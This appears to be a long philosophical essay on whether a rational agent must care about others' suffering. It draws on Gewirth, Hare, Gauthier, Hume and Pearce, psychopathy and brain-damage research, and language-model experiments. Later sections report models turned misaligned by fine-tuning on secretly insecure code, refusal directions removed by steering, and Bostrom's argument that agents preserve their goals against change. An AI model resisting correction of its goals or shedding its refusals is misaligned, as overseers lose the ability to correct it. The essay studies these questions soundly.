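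Deryck Beyleveld (1991) defended Gewirth's argument by reconstructing it and testing every published criticism against it. He concluded that resistance to the argument came from misunderstanding its method. Andrew Chitty later objected that the visitor claims her right on prudential grounds, so she need not extend it to anyone else. Beyleveld and Bos replied to him in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*.

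Their defence relies on instrumental rationality. The visitor can escape its demands by giving up an end such as finishing her novel, but she can't give up the freedom and well-being she needs to have any ends at all and still be an agent. She must therefore defend them because she is an agent, whatever she happens to want. On Beyleveld's view, she must also hold that others ought not to interfere with them, and because her only ground for this is that she is an agent, she must hold the same about the burned man's freedom and well-being.

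Beyleveld makes it harder to dismiss the visitor's claim as a personal wish, but the problem with step 3 remains. "I ought to defend my own agency, because I am an agent" applies equally to the man, so he ought to defend his. It doesn't follow that the visitor ought to defend it for him. That would follow only if his needs placed her under an obligation, and Korsgaard admitted that consistency alone can't establish that they do.

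If Gewirth's argument did work, the visitor would have to do more than leave the burned man alone. Gewirth thought that someone on a beach with a rope must throw it to a drowning man if he can do so without comparable loss to himself. The visitor would also have to fetch the morphine, because the burned man can hardly pursue any purpose in such agony. But his suffering would matter because it interferes with his agency. Gewirth could add that being free of pain is one of the man's purposes. That is true of him, but a newborn baby with the same burns has no purposes in Gewirth's sense.

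### Prescribing for everyone

R. M. Hare derived a commitment to other people from the meaning of moral words. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that anyone who makes a moral judgement prescribes the same thing for every exactly similar case, including one in which she and the other person change places. If the visitor says she ought to leave the man in pain, she also prescribes that others leave her in pain if she is ever burned and wants relief as badly as he does. Hare's argument doesn't depend on how likely this is, so an agent that could never be burned would make the same commitment.

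Most people couldn't sincerely accept it, but Hare realised that a fanatic could. His example was a Nazi who wants to exterminate the Jews and honestly says that others should kill him too if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare thought such people were rare, but admitted he couldn't show this man to be inconsistent.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to do better by arguing that anyone who fully represents another person's suffering to herself must come to want, as strongly as that person does, not to suffer like that if she were in their place. The Nazi would then have to weigh his ideal against everything his victims want, and their wants would almost certainly outweigh it. This argument works only if no one can fully understand another person's agony without forming such a preference, which many philosophers doubt.

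The visitor isn't a fanatic, but she can avoid a commitment to caring about others more easily than a fanatic can, by making no judgements about what anyone ought to do. Hare allowed that such an amoralist doesn't contradict herself. She gives up the use of moral language, so she can't complain that anyone has treated her unfairly, but she may not mind that.

Michael Smith, who tied reasons to what people would want if they were fully rational, tried to rule out this escape. In *The Moral Problem*, he argued that all fully rational agents would want the same things in the same circumstances. Otherwise, two people who disagreed about whether there is a reason to help the man could both be right, because each would be talking only about what they themselves would want. Smith pointed to past moral arguments that ended in agreement, such as the one over slavery, as grounds for hope that people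 would converge. He acknowledged that they might never do so, in which case there would be no reasons of the kind he had in mind.

Agreement among human beings is weak evidence for Smith's claim that rational agents would converge on the same values, because human beings have much in common besides reason, including their dependence on one another. Sharon Street's coherent Caligula seems to be a counterexample, though Smith could deny that Caligula is fully rational. Even if rational agents did converge, they might all value only knowledge.

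Smith later argued that an ideal agent needs its later self not to undermine its thinking or plans, so it would want not to interfere with the exercise of its rational capacities and would want to help preserve them. He extended these desires to other agents' capacities. The argument depends mostly on this extension, because it is easier to see why an agent would care about its own future thinking than why it would care about a stranger's.

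### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard's view and Smith's later one are versions of constitutivism, which tries to derive norms from what it is to be an agent. Constitutivists usually draw a comparison with chess. People who move their rooks diagonally aren't playing chess at all, and something similar is supposed to be true of an agent who ignores the norms of agency.

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) asked why anyone should care about being an agent. Suppose someone agrees that agents must value humanity but says she would rather be a *shmagent*, who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim or commitment the constitutivist says agents must have. If she needs a reason to be an agent and not a shmagent, that reason can't come from agency itself. Enoch concluded that norms can't come from what is constitutive of action.

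Many constitutivists reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. People can ask whether to play chess without playing it, but they can't ask whether to be agents without already acting as agents, because asking for reasons is something agents do. Enoch's side can answer that a prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day can't escape the game either, but this alone doesn't give him a reason to try to win.

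Other replies don't rely on inescapability. In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Hille Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents genuine reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems right, since someone who became a nurse on a whim still has a reason to check the dose. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Matthew Silverstein also thinks philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, because both sides have misunderstood where agency's norms get their authority.

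The visitor raises a different problem for constitutivists, because the part of agency that nobody can escape seems thin. It includes having ends, choosing means and asking what to do, and she does all of these when she looks for her page. If a constitutivist defines "agent" to include valuing everyone's humanity, the visitor can fail to be an agent in that sense and still sit there and read. To show that she is committed to caring about others, the constitutivist has to derive that concern from the part of agency she can't escape, which requires something like Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public.

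### What a bargain can buy

Perhaps the visitor would take more notice if there were something to gain by helping. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that morality is a set of limits on the pursuit of self-interest which self-interested people have reason to accept. He saw that when everyone tries to do as well as possible for themselves, they often all do worse than they could have.

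Suppose two farmers promise to help each other with the harvest. The table shows each outcome's value to the first farmer, then to the second.

| | Second farmer helps | Second farmer doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| First farmer helps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First farmer doesn't help | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the first farmer gains a point by not helping, whatever the second does, and the same is true of the second. If each farmer does what scores best, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by helping each other.

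Gauthier called people who always choose in this way straightforward maximisers. A constrained maximiser helps if and only if she expects that the other person will help too and that both will gain. If people could see each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers would get 3 with one another, while straightforward maximisers would never get more than 1, because nobody would trust them.

In real life people can only guess who is constrained. Suppose half the farmers are constrained, two constrained farmers recognise each other 80% of the time, and straightforward farmers fool constrained ones 20% of the time. A constrained farmer then averages 2.6 with her own kind and 0.8 with the others, or 1.7 overall. A straightforward farmer averages 1.6 with constrained farmers and 1 with her own kind, or 1.3 overall. But if straightforward farmers can fool constrained ones half the time, they average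 1.75 and constrained farmers only 1.55. So Gauthier's argument gives people less reason to be honest the better they are at deceiving others.

Keeping the promise is also a problem, because once her neighbour has brought in her harvest, a farmer still does better by staying at home than by helping in return. Gauthier held that keeping the promise is rational because it expresses a disposition that was rational to have. Derek Parfit objected that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. Someone might benefit from being known to carry out insane threats, but that doesn't make it rational to carry one out.

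Even if Gauthier was right about promises, the visitor hasn't made one, and the burned man has little to bargain with. He could offer her money for the morphine if he were rich, but if he is poor, friendless and likely to die before morning, he can't reward or punish her. Gauthier added a rule against improving one's position by making someone else's worse, but she isn't doing that. He accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities.

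She might still join a scheme in which everyone agrees to help anyone who is badly hurt, since she could be hurt herself. This would be sensible insurance for most people, but of little use to Sidgwick's strong man and of none to an agent that never needed help. Joining also would not make her care about others. Sidgwick observed that an egoist who is shown that promoting the general happiness serves his interests will accept it only as a means to his own happiness.

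Other theories that base morality on agreement include the weak more easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Gauthier's Hobbesian approach with the Kantian one of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who assume that people are committed to justifying their moral rules to everyone. The visitor could hardly justify to the burned man a rule that let her keep reading. But if she cares whether she can justify herself to him, she already respects him a good deal.

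### Creatures that can't fight back

Hume traced justice to its usefulness and recognized that this had implications for the weak. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that rules of property exist because people are somewhat selfish and goods are somewhat scarce. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would call anything "mine". After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will save their lives, regardless of who owned it.

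He then imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but so weak that they could never resist or make people feel their resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, strictly speaking. They would have no property, because they would have to give up whatever we wanted. Their only protection would be our compassion and kindness. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac calls the condition they fail to meet "the rough equality of power".

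Hume thought that animals were plainly in this position. He also gave an example of how fragile the protection is. Europeans were so much more powerful than the peoples they called barbarous Indians that they were tempted to think of them as being in the same position, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

A few lines later, Hume imagined human beings who could each survive and reproduce entirely alone. He thought such a being would be incapable of justice, because it would gain nothing by restraining itself and would always put itself first. It closely resembles the agent to whom Kant's argument from need failed to apply. But Hume also assumed that these solitary beings loved only themselves, which doesn't follow from self-sufficiency alone, since an agent that needed nobody could still be kind.

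For the moment, the burned man is much like one of Hume's powerless creatures. He can't make the visitor help him, he can't retaliate, and he has nothing to trade. He can reason as well as she can, but Hume's creatures were rational too. Hume thought we would owe such creatures gentle treatment, which is what the man needs. But he also thought that humanity is a sentiment, and he didn't claim that every rational being must have it. He offered no argument that would protect the creatures from a stronger species that reasoned perfectly but felt no compassion.

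## Can an agent understand suffering fully and not care about it?

Hume's view allows for a species that reasons perfectly about weaker creatures and feels nothing for them. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* that such a species wouldn't fully understand those creatures' pain, because a mind that did couldn't be indifferent to it.

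Pearce begins with the objection that some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. He replies that such knowledge comes in degrees, and that a mind can represent the formal properties that determine what another mind will do next without representing what it feels like to be that mind. He imagines a robot with no experience of its own that could turn all the matter it reached into bliss or misery without understanding the difference. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence, he argues, would represent both the formal properties of other minds and what they feel.

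Pearce models full understanding of suffering on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who watch someone being touched feel a touch on their own body. He says a mind that responded this way to everything anyone can feel could no more hurt people wantonly than hurt itself. He regards ordinary people's inability to feel what others feel as an intellectual failure, because other people's pain is an objective feature of the world. Everyone feels as if they are at the centre of the world, and he thinks natural selection favoured this illusion.

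*Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of Pearce's online posts, contains his boldest version of the claim. He writes that extreme distress is disturbing in itself, so it may make no sense to say that someone understands it from the inside but is indifferent to it. In his view, a sadist who enjoys someone's panic misunderstands what the panic is like. Pearce compares the sadist to someone with an electrode in their brain that makes everything seem funny, even their own child drowning.

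The argument can be written like this:

1. Anyone who fully understands the burned man's agony knows what it is like for him.
2. Nobody knows this without feeling something like it.
3. Agony makes whoever feels it want it to stop.
4. So anyone who fully understands his agony wants it to stop.

If this is right, the visitor who keeps reading lacks some knowledge, and even a follower of Hume could call that a fault. But the man might not welcome everything a better-informed visitor would do. Pearce allows that the kind of superintelligence he describes might rebuild human beings into something more blissful.

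### Predicting, knowing and being moved

People use "understanding suffering" to mean three things. The visitor can predict that the man will groan when a nurse touches his dressings. She might also know what his pain is like, perhaps because she was once badly burned. And she might want it to stop.

It is possible to predict suffering without knowing what it is like, and vice versa. A doctor who has never had a migraine can predict the course of one better than most of her patients, while a baby with a burn knows what the pain is like but can't predict its course. Pearce's argument needs a tighter connection than this between knowing what suffering is like and being moved by it.

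Memory poses a problem for Pearce's second step. A woman who had kidney stones ten years ago knows what they are like, although she no longer feels the pain. Pearce could reply that her memory captures the pain only faintly. But that would imply that hardly anyone fully understands even their own past agonies, and it would make "fully understanding" a pain mean having it.

His third step also leaves open whether an agent who shares someone's agony would want to stop that person's suffering or only her own. As Hume's account of sympathy suggested, the visitor could end her own distress by leaving the room. Fulkerson and Cohen report in *The Agony of Reason* that people who can't suffer physically, including some with severe leprosy, tend to ignore bells or lights meant to warn them of injury. The signals work only when they are intense enough to cause suffering, and then people want to switch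 off the alarm but aren't strongly moved to avoid the injury. A visitor wired to the burned man's nerves might likewise disconnect herself before giving him morphine.

Pearce answers that the visitor would have no good reason to put her own relief first. He describes Jane, who eats a burger because her own wish for it is vivid, while she only dimly grasps the cow's much stronger wish not to die. He thinks Jane has mistaken a limit on what she can perceive for a fact about what matters, and he compares her to someone who spends her savings and leaves her elderly self destitute. But a visitor who fully understood the man's agony would also understand that it was his, so Pearce needs a further premise about impartiality, close to the one that Sidgwick couldn't prove to an egoist.

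Real mirror-touch synaesthetes offer only weak support. In 2007, Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward found that these synaesthetes scored higher than other people on questions about emotional reactions to others. In 2016, Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues found no sign of heightened empathy in them. Neither result shows what a perfect version of the condition would do, but feeling on one's own cheek a touch seen on someone else's evidently doesn't guarantee unusual kindness.

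### Modelling a mind without sharing its feelings

In *Sympathetic Minds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky offers an explanation of why understanding and caring seem so hard to separate. He argues that brains are too complicated for people to work out from scratch, so they predict one another by putting their own brains into a similar state, which he calls empathy. Sympathy, such as wincing when someone else winces, is a further step, and he thinks it evolved because it led people to help their relatives and allies.

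A machine could instead predict the burned man by building a separate model of him, perhaps using methods quite different from his brain's, and keeping the model's states apart from its own. Yudkowsky writes, "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes." To see how people would look to such a machine, he suggests imagining oneself as a complicated woodsaw with levers, some of which produce coins while others fire a bullet.

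Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares respond to people who expect a sufficiently smart artificial intelligence to truly understand others' pain, and therefore to care, in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They use curiosity as an analogy. Humans investigate things partly because they enjoy finding out, and a mind that never investigated anything would soon fail. But a mind could also investigate because it had calculated that the information would probably be useful. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without looking forward to the thrill of winning.

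Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a machine that wants only to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. It correctly predicts that if it rebuilt itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that there would be fewer cubes, so it decides against it. They compare this to offering a person a pill that would make her care about nothing but titanium cubes. Her future self would be grateful, but that gives her no reason to take it.

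The example convincingly shows that a machine can forecast what happiness or agony would do to a mind, including its own, and care only about the effect on cubes. But Pearce can say that the machine has only modelled happiness from the outside, and the example doesn't show what would happen if it knew what happiness feels like.

A harder case for him is a machine that predicts the burned man's behavior by running a copy of his brain so detailed that the copy suffers too. The copy, which is part of the machine, would know exactly what the man's agony is like. But if it had no connection to the parts that control the machine's actions, the machine would keep making cubes.

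Pearce might reply that the machine as a whole doesn't understand the pain until its mind takes in what the copy feels and responds to it. But if understanding an experience requires responding as the sufferer does, nobody could understand a creature that yearned for titanium cubes without starting to make cubes. Pearce doubts that anything could feel such a yearning, and he may be right. Even so, his standard makes caring part of what "full understanding" means, which leaves open whether a very clever agent would have that kind of understanding. A defender of Pearce's view, replying to a comment on his essay, grants that an artificial intelligence with no experience at all could take over the world.

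*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that learning minds share feelings by default, because a system that learns about the world will tend to represent an action in the same way whoever performs it. If the system has learned that its own burns are bad, some of that badness should spread to the sight of other people's burns. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that brains easily attach different feelings to similar situations. A brain could register "burn" in both cases and soon learn that only its own burns hurt. Even if the badness spreads at first, further learning could undo it.

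### Pain that people don't mind

Pearce's third step assumes that pain motivates whoever feels it. In 1928, the neurologists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a brain-damaged woman who said that pinpricks hurt but didn't pull away from them, a condition they called pain asymbolia. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six more cases in 1988, all with damage that included the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. The patients could feel painful stimuli and tell a sharp one from a dull one, but they didn't withdraw or grimace normally, and some of them smiled or laughed during the tests. They also didn't react normally to threatening gestures.

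Nikola Grahek argued in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* that patients with pain asymbolia still have the sensation of pain but have lost the part that makes it unpleasant. If so, they aren't in agony in Pearce's sense, and his argument survives. Colin Klein objects in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015) that these patients also ignore threats, whereas someone who had merely lost the unpleasant part of pain should still flinch from a blow. He concludes that their pain is normal and that they have stopped caring about their bodies. If Klein is right, even your own pain moves you only if you already care about your body, so an agent could share the burned man's pain and remain calm if it didn't care what happened to him.

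David Bain agrees with Klein that people with pain asymbolia no longer care about their bodies, but he thinks this is why their pain has lost its unpleasantness. Pearce could accept that too, since on Bain's account it would still be impossible to feel unpleasant pain and not mind it.

We can't tell from the evidence which of these readings is right. It comes from a handful of people, most of whom had other effects of brain damage, and doctors tested them with pins and pinches, not with anything like deep burns. It shows that someone can sincerely report pain and be almost untroubled by it, but not that anyone can suffer terribly and not mind, and it is hard to imagine what such a case would look like.

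Fulkerson and Cohen make another observation that counts against Pearce. Someone who decides to spend the afternoon at the beach instead of finishing a paper may feel little further urge to work on the paper. Someone who decides to have a painful injection still has to fight the urge to move once the needle goes in, although she is certain she chose correctly. The pain motivates her whatever she concludes about it. If pain's motivating force doesn't come from understanding it, it isn't obvious why understanding someone else's pain better should motivate anyone.

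### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy seems to be the natural test case. Researchers who study offenders usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which an assessor scores 20 traits from an interview and official records. One of its two factors covers callous and manipulative traits, and the other covers an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle.

People with high psychopathy scores seem to recognise suffering fairly well. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* used a test in which prisoners look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The correlation between test results and psychopathy scores was 0.087, which was not statistically significant. *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy* compared people who rated themselves high or low on psychopathic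 traits. The two groups rated the intensity of pain similarly but reported different levels of concern for others.

*Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* used a questionnaire that separately scored how much the men took other people's perspectives and how much concern they felt for them. Men with high psychopathy scored lower on both, and the difference was larger for concern. When the researchers adjusted each score for the other, the gap in perspective-taking was no longer significant, but the gap in concern remained. This suggests that people can have little concern for others even when their ability to take others' perspectives is fairly intact. But the men rated themselves, and a man who is bad at taking other people's perspectives may misjudge how well he does it.

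A brain-imaging experiment complicates the idea that psychopaths can't feel what others feel. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed films of hands touching lovingly, painfully or dismissively to 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men. Brain areas that were active when the men had such experiences themselves responded less in the offenders than in the others. When the researchers asked everyone to try to empathize with the people in the films, most of the difference disappeared. Perhaps psychopaths can share other people's feelings but usually don't. Pearce could object that some activity in the same brain areas falls far short of fully grasping someone's agony, and no brain scan can show that he is wrong.

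It is also unclear whether psychopaths know that hurting people is wrong. *Psychopaths and blame* explains a test that psychologists first used with children. Even three-year-olds say that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. In 1995, James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. He expected the psychopaths to treat hitting as wrong only because it broke the rules. Instead, they said that nearly everything, including talking in class, was wrong even if the teacher allowed it. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other patients did. Blair thought they might have been trying to show that they had learned the rules, which could have helped them get released.

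To get round this problem, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) used a forced-choice version in which calling everything wrong didn't improve a participant's score. Among 109 offenders, total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well people separated moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but some groups of psychopathic traits and IQ did.

In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. The three groups made similar judgements. All found it worse, for instance, to harm someone with their own hands than at a distance. If the psychopaths meant what they said, they are a problem for judgement internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements always motivate to some degree. But the experiment recorded only judgements, so the claim that psychopaths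 don't care rests on their diagnosis. A study with 14 psychopaths could also easily miss a modest difference in judgement.

Later work mostly fits Cima's result. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that these traits affected what people said they would do but not what they said was acceptable. However, *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study suggesting that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in what they accept themselves and in what they think society accepts.

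*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard moral dilemmas are a poor test, because they were designed to examine abstract principles and people can answer them without responding emotionally to anyone's distress. If so, psychopaths' normal answers may show only that they know what other people would say.

Some reviewers doubt that psychopaths differ from other people as much as their reputation suggests. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths concluded in 2020 that research using the Psychopathy Checklist didn't support the common claim that high scorers have no conscience. Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, note that findings of weaker emotional reactions are inconsistent, and consider whether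 different ways of measuring psychopathy explain this. Psychopaths are therefore poor examples of total indifference, but they are better evidence that people who recognise pain equally well can differ in how much they care about it.

### When the brain loses the response

Brain damage allows clearer comparisons, since doctors may know what a patient was like before. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, EVR, who had surgery for a tumour that damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead and above the eyes. His intelligence remained well above average, and he could still reason competently about hypothetical moral problems. But he lost his job, his savings and his marriage through a series of bad decisions. When Damasio and colleagues later showed disturbing pictures to patients with similar damage, the patients showed little of the skin sweating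 that normally signals emotion, unless they had to describe what they saw.

Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) presented moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to this area, 12 with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 healthy people. The six were more willing than the others to endorse acts such as smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding and killing a whole group. But like the others, they rejected abandoning a baby merely to escape the trouble of looking after it. The patients seem to have lost some of the horror of killing someone directly without becoming indifferent, since they still thought it mattered how many people died.

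Janelle Beadle, Sergio Paradiso and Daniel Tranel (2018) tested behaviour more directly. Eight patients with ventromedial damage could give money to a person who seemed to be suffering, and they gave less than the comparison groups did. That fits the idea that people can know about someone's suffering and be less moved by it, but the sample was small, and the damage also affects decisions that have nothing to do with other people.

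The age at which the damage happens seems to matter. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike EVR, they reasoned poorly even about hypothetical moral problems, and thought mainly about avoiding punishment. Perhaps people need normal emotional responses to learn about right and wrong, but can keep much of what they learned if they lose those responses later. Two cases can't establish this, but if it is true, it limits what patients like EVR can tell us, because their knowledge of other people's suffering may date from a time when that suffering moved them.

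### What language models can show

Researchers can build artificial systems that reason about pain and then change parts of those systems, whereas they can't raise a child who has no feelings to see what it concludes about pain. Language models, for example, learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of mostly human writing. Developers then train them further to give answers that people approve of.

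Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as one person's survival and a sum of money. They checked whether the answers fitted a single ranking with consistent strengths of preference. Larger and more capable models were more consistent and rarely had circular preferences. Judging by its choices between lives, GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones.

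More capable models therefore had more coherent preferences, but as the paperclip example showed, an agent can be perfectly consistent whatever weight it gives to suffering. Forcing a model to choose may also create preferences it wouldn't otherwise express, since a model that gives all lives equal weight still has to pick one. Larger models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that this was because the models had learned from much the same text.

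*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasons that models give for their choices. The study used 640 versions of a case in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and another model classified the reasons. Overall, a model's general ability did not correlate significantly with whether it appealed more to consequences or to rules and duties. But more capable models appealed more to consequences when the groups differed in size, and more to duties when the groups were equal. Models that reasoned before choosing relied more on duties, while those that explained a choice afterwards relied more on consequences, so a model's stated reason may not be what led to its choice.

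Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) showed how easily the values a model expresses can change. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics. Afterwards, the model gave disturbing answers to eight open-ended questions about 20% of the time. It said, for instance, that machines should enslave humans, and it suggested dangerous things to a bored user. When the team trained the model on the same flawed code but had the users request it for a computer security class, the effect almost vanished. The model had apparently learned something about the character of an assistant who would secretly write bad code.

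Betley and colleagues counted only answers that another model judged coherent. In later experiments, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and other harmful examples. The models gave disturbing answers about 40% of the time, yet 99% of their answers were coherent. So a model's expressed values can change sharply without its answers becoming incoherent. But coherence is a weak test of ability, and it doesn't show that the models could still reason as well as before.

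In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) altered three small models while they were running. A model represents what it processes as long lists of numbers, and researchers can sometimes find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a particular tendency. The team removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests and, in a separate condition, added one that made the models more inclined to say they were conscious. The table shows how much mind the models then attributed to various things on a scale from 0 to 10, next to the average answers of 500 people.

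| | Unaltered models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Natural objects | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

The changes didn't significantly affect how well the models worked out what people in stories believe. So a model can become much more likely to attribute minds to things without getting better or worse at predicting those minds. Adding the consciousness direction also moved the models' answers to 95 survey questions, including some about moral values, closer to people's answers.

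None of this measured concern. A model could attribute more mind to animals and still not care what happens to them. The result also doesn't show that a model understands other minds better if it thinks it is conscious. The altered model attributed almost as much mind to technology and natural objects as to animals, so its ratings were much further from human opinion than those of the unaltered models.

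### Values learned along with facts

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, thinks that a language model can't learn what people know without also learning what they value. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he traces values back to the need of living things to keep themselves alive. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it, so the animal avoids the mistake without natural selection having to eliminate it. Because language models have no life to maintain, Heylighen concludes that they have no drives of their own and can't suffer. But the text they learn from is full of human preferences, which they absorb along with the facts.

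Heylighen argues that they need these values to be intelligent. Any real situation has too many possible actions and consequences for a computer to work through. Philosophers and engineers call this the frame problem. People avoid it because they use their values to judge what is relevant. When a nurse hears a groan, she doesn't first consider its pitch or its effect on the furniture. Heylighen thinks that language models have learned the same sense of relevance from human text, so the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals, doesn't apply to them.

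If Heylighen is right, he and Pearce disagree about what concern requires. On Heylighen's view, a model that can't feel anything could still reliably apply the human judgement that suffering matters. The burned man might not object to a model that did only this, as long as he got morphine. But it is doubtful that applying the judgement would amount to wanting people not to suffer, since Heylighen also denies that such models want anything for themselves.

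The argument about relevance seems right, but suffering can also be relevant to an agent that isn't kind. A torturer, too, attends to the groan and ignores the curtains. Human writing contains the values of torturers as well as nurses, and experiments by Betley and colleagues suggest that a little further training can change which of these values a model expresses. Heylighen himself says the real task is to make sure models apply the ethical values they have learned.

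His account also explains why these experiments can't show where reasoning alone would lead. If a model recommends morphine for the burned man, the answer may come from reasoning or from repeating what many people have written about pain. A cruel answer is no better as evidence, since the training text also includes plenty of villains. Using more data and computing power doesn't separate the two explanations, because a more capable model may just be better at reproducing human attitudes. Developers also train models to express the values they prefer, and may do so more thoroughly with larger models.

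Removing every moral judgement from the training text would still leave evidence of how people feel about suffering. In a description of a burns ward, nobody may say that pain is bad, but people hurry, lower their voices, and ask the patient where it hurts. A system that learned nothing from human beings would not pick up these attitudes. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, came close to that, since it started with the rules and no human games. But it has no concept of people, let alone concern for their suffering.

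## Would an ultra-intelligent agent reason its way to concern for human suffering?

No experiment yet shows where reasoning alone would lead, so philosophers have to argue about it, and most start from Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph and claimed that more or less every point on it represents a possible agent. On this view, a machine could be as intelligent as you like and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

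The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a highly intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid would soon lose its intelligence.

Bostrom's claim is about which agents are possible, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the researcher Stuart Armstrong for wording the thesis so that a highly intelligent agent seems about equally likely to have any set of motives. A nurse could hate all her patients, but that doesn't make such nurses as common as kind ones. Bostrom thought people might manage to build a superintelligence that valued human welfare, though one that cared only about the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build. So his thesis doesn't establish the prediction claim, that a highly intelligent agent would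 be indifferent to suffering.

Like other researchers in the field, Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly, for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and he avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. Parfit's man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. An objectivist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and say that a superintelligent machine might ignore a reason that a fully rational agent would respond to.

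The Humean theory of motivation would support the thesis, because it blocks the objection that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs, and that these beliefs bring certain motives. But Bostrom described three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs can move an agent on their own:

- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever those beliefs move it to do.
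- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that have this power.
- Its mind might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, though its builders could still make it pursue any goal.

The first possibility supports the prediction claim less than it seems to. An agent whose belief about suffering moves it a little, but never enough, isn't indifferent in the sense used here, though the outcome for the burned man might be the same. The second seems odd for an agent that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, since people have these beliefs. Bostrom would answer that fully grasping moral facts may require some faculty that planning doesn't. The third is hard to assess because nobody knows what such a mind would be like.

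### Why an agent would keep its ends

An agent that started out indifferent to human suffering might think about its goals and change them. Bostrom argued that it would usually have a reason not to, because it is more likely to achieve its current goals if its future self still has them. He called keeping the same goals "goal-content integrity" and thought it would matter more than survival to some machines, because a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive.

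In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and wonders whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for "better". It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips, and by that standard it should nearly always keep the goal it has. The machine that turned down happiness because it would mean fewer titanium cubes reasoned the same way.

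Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that did this must have wanted something like "paperclips, until I find a worthier goal" all along, rather than simply paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he was defending.

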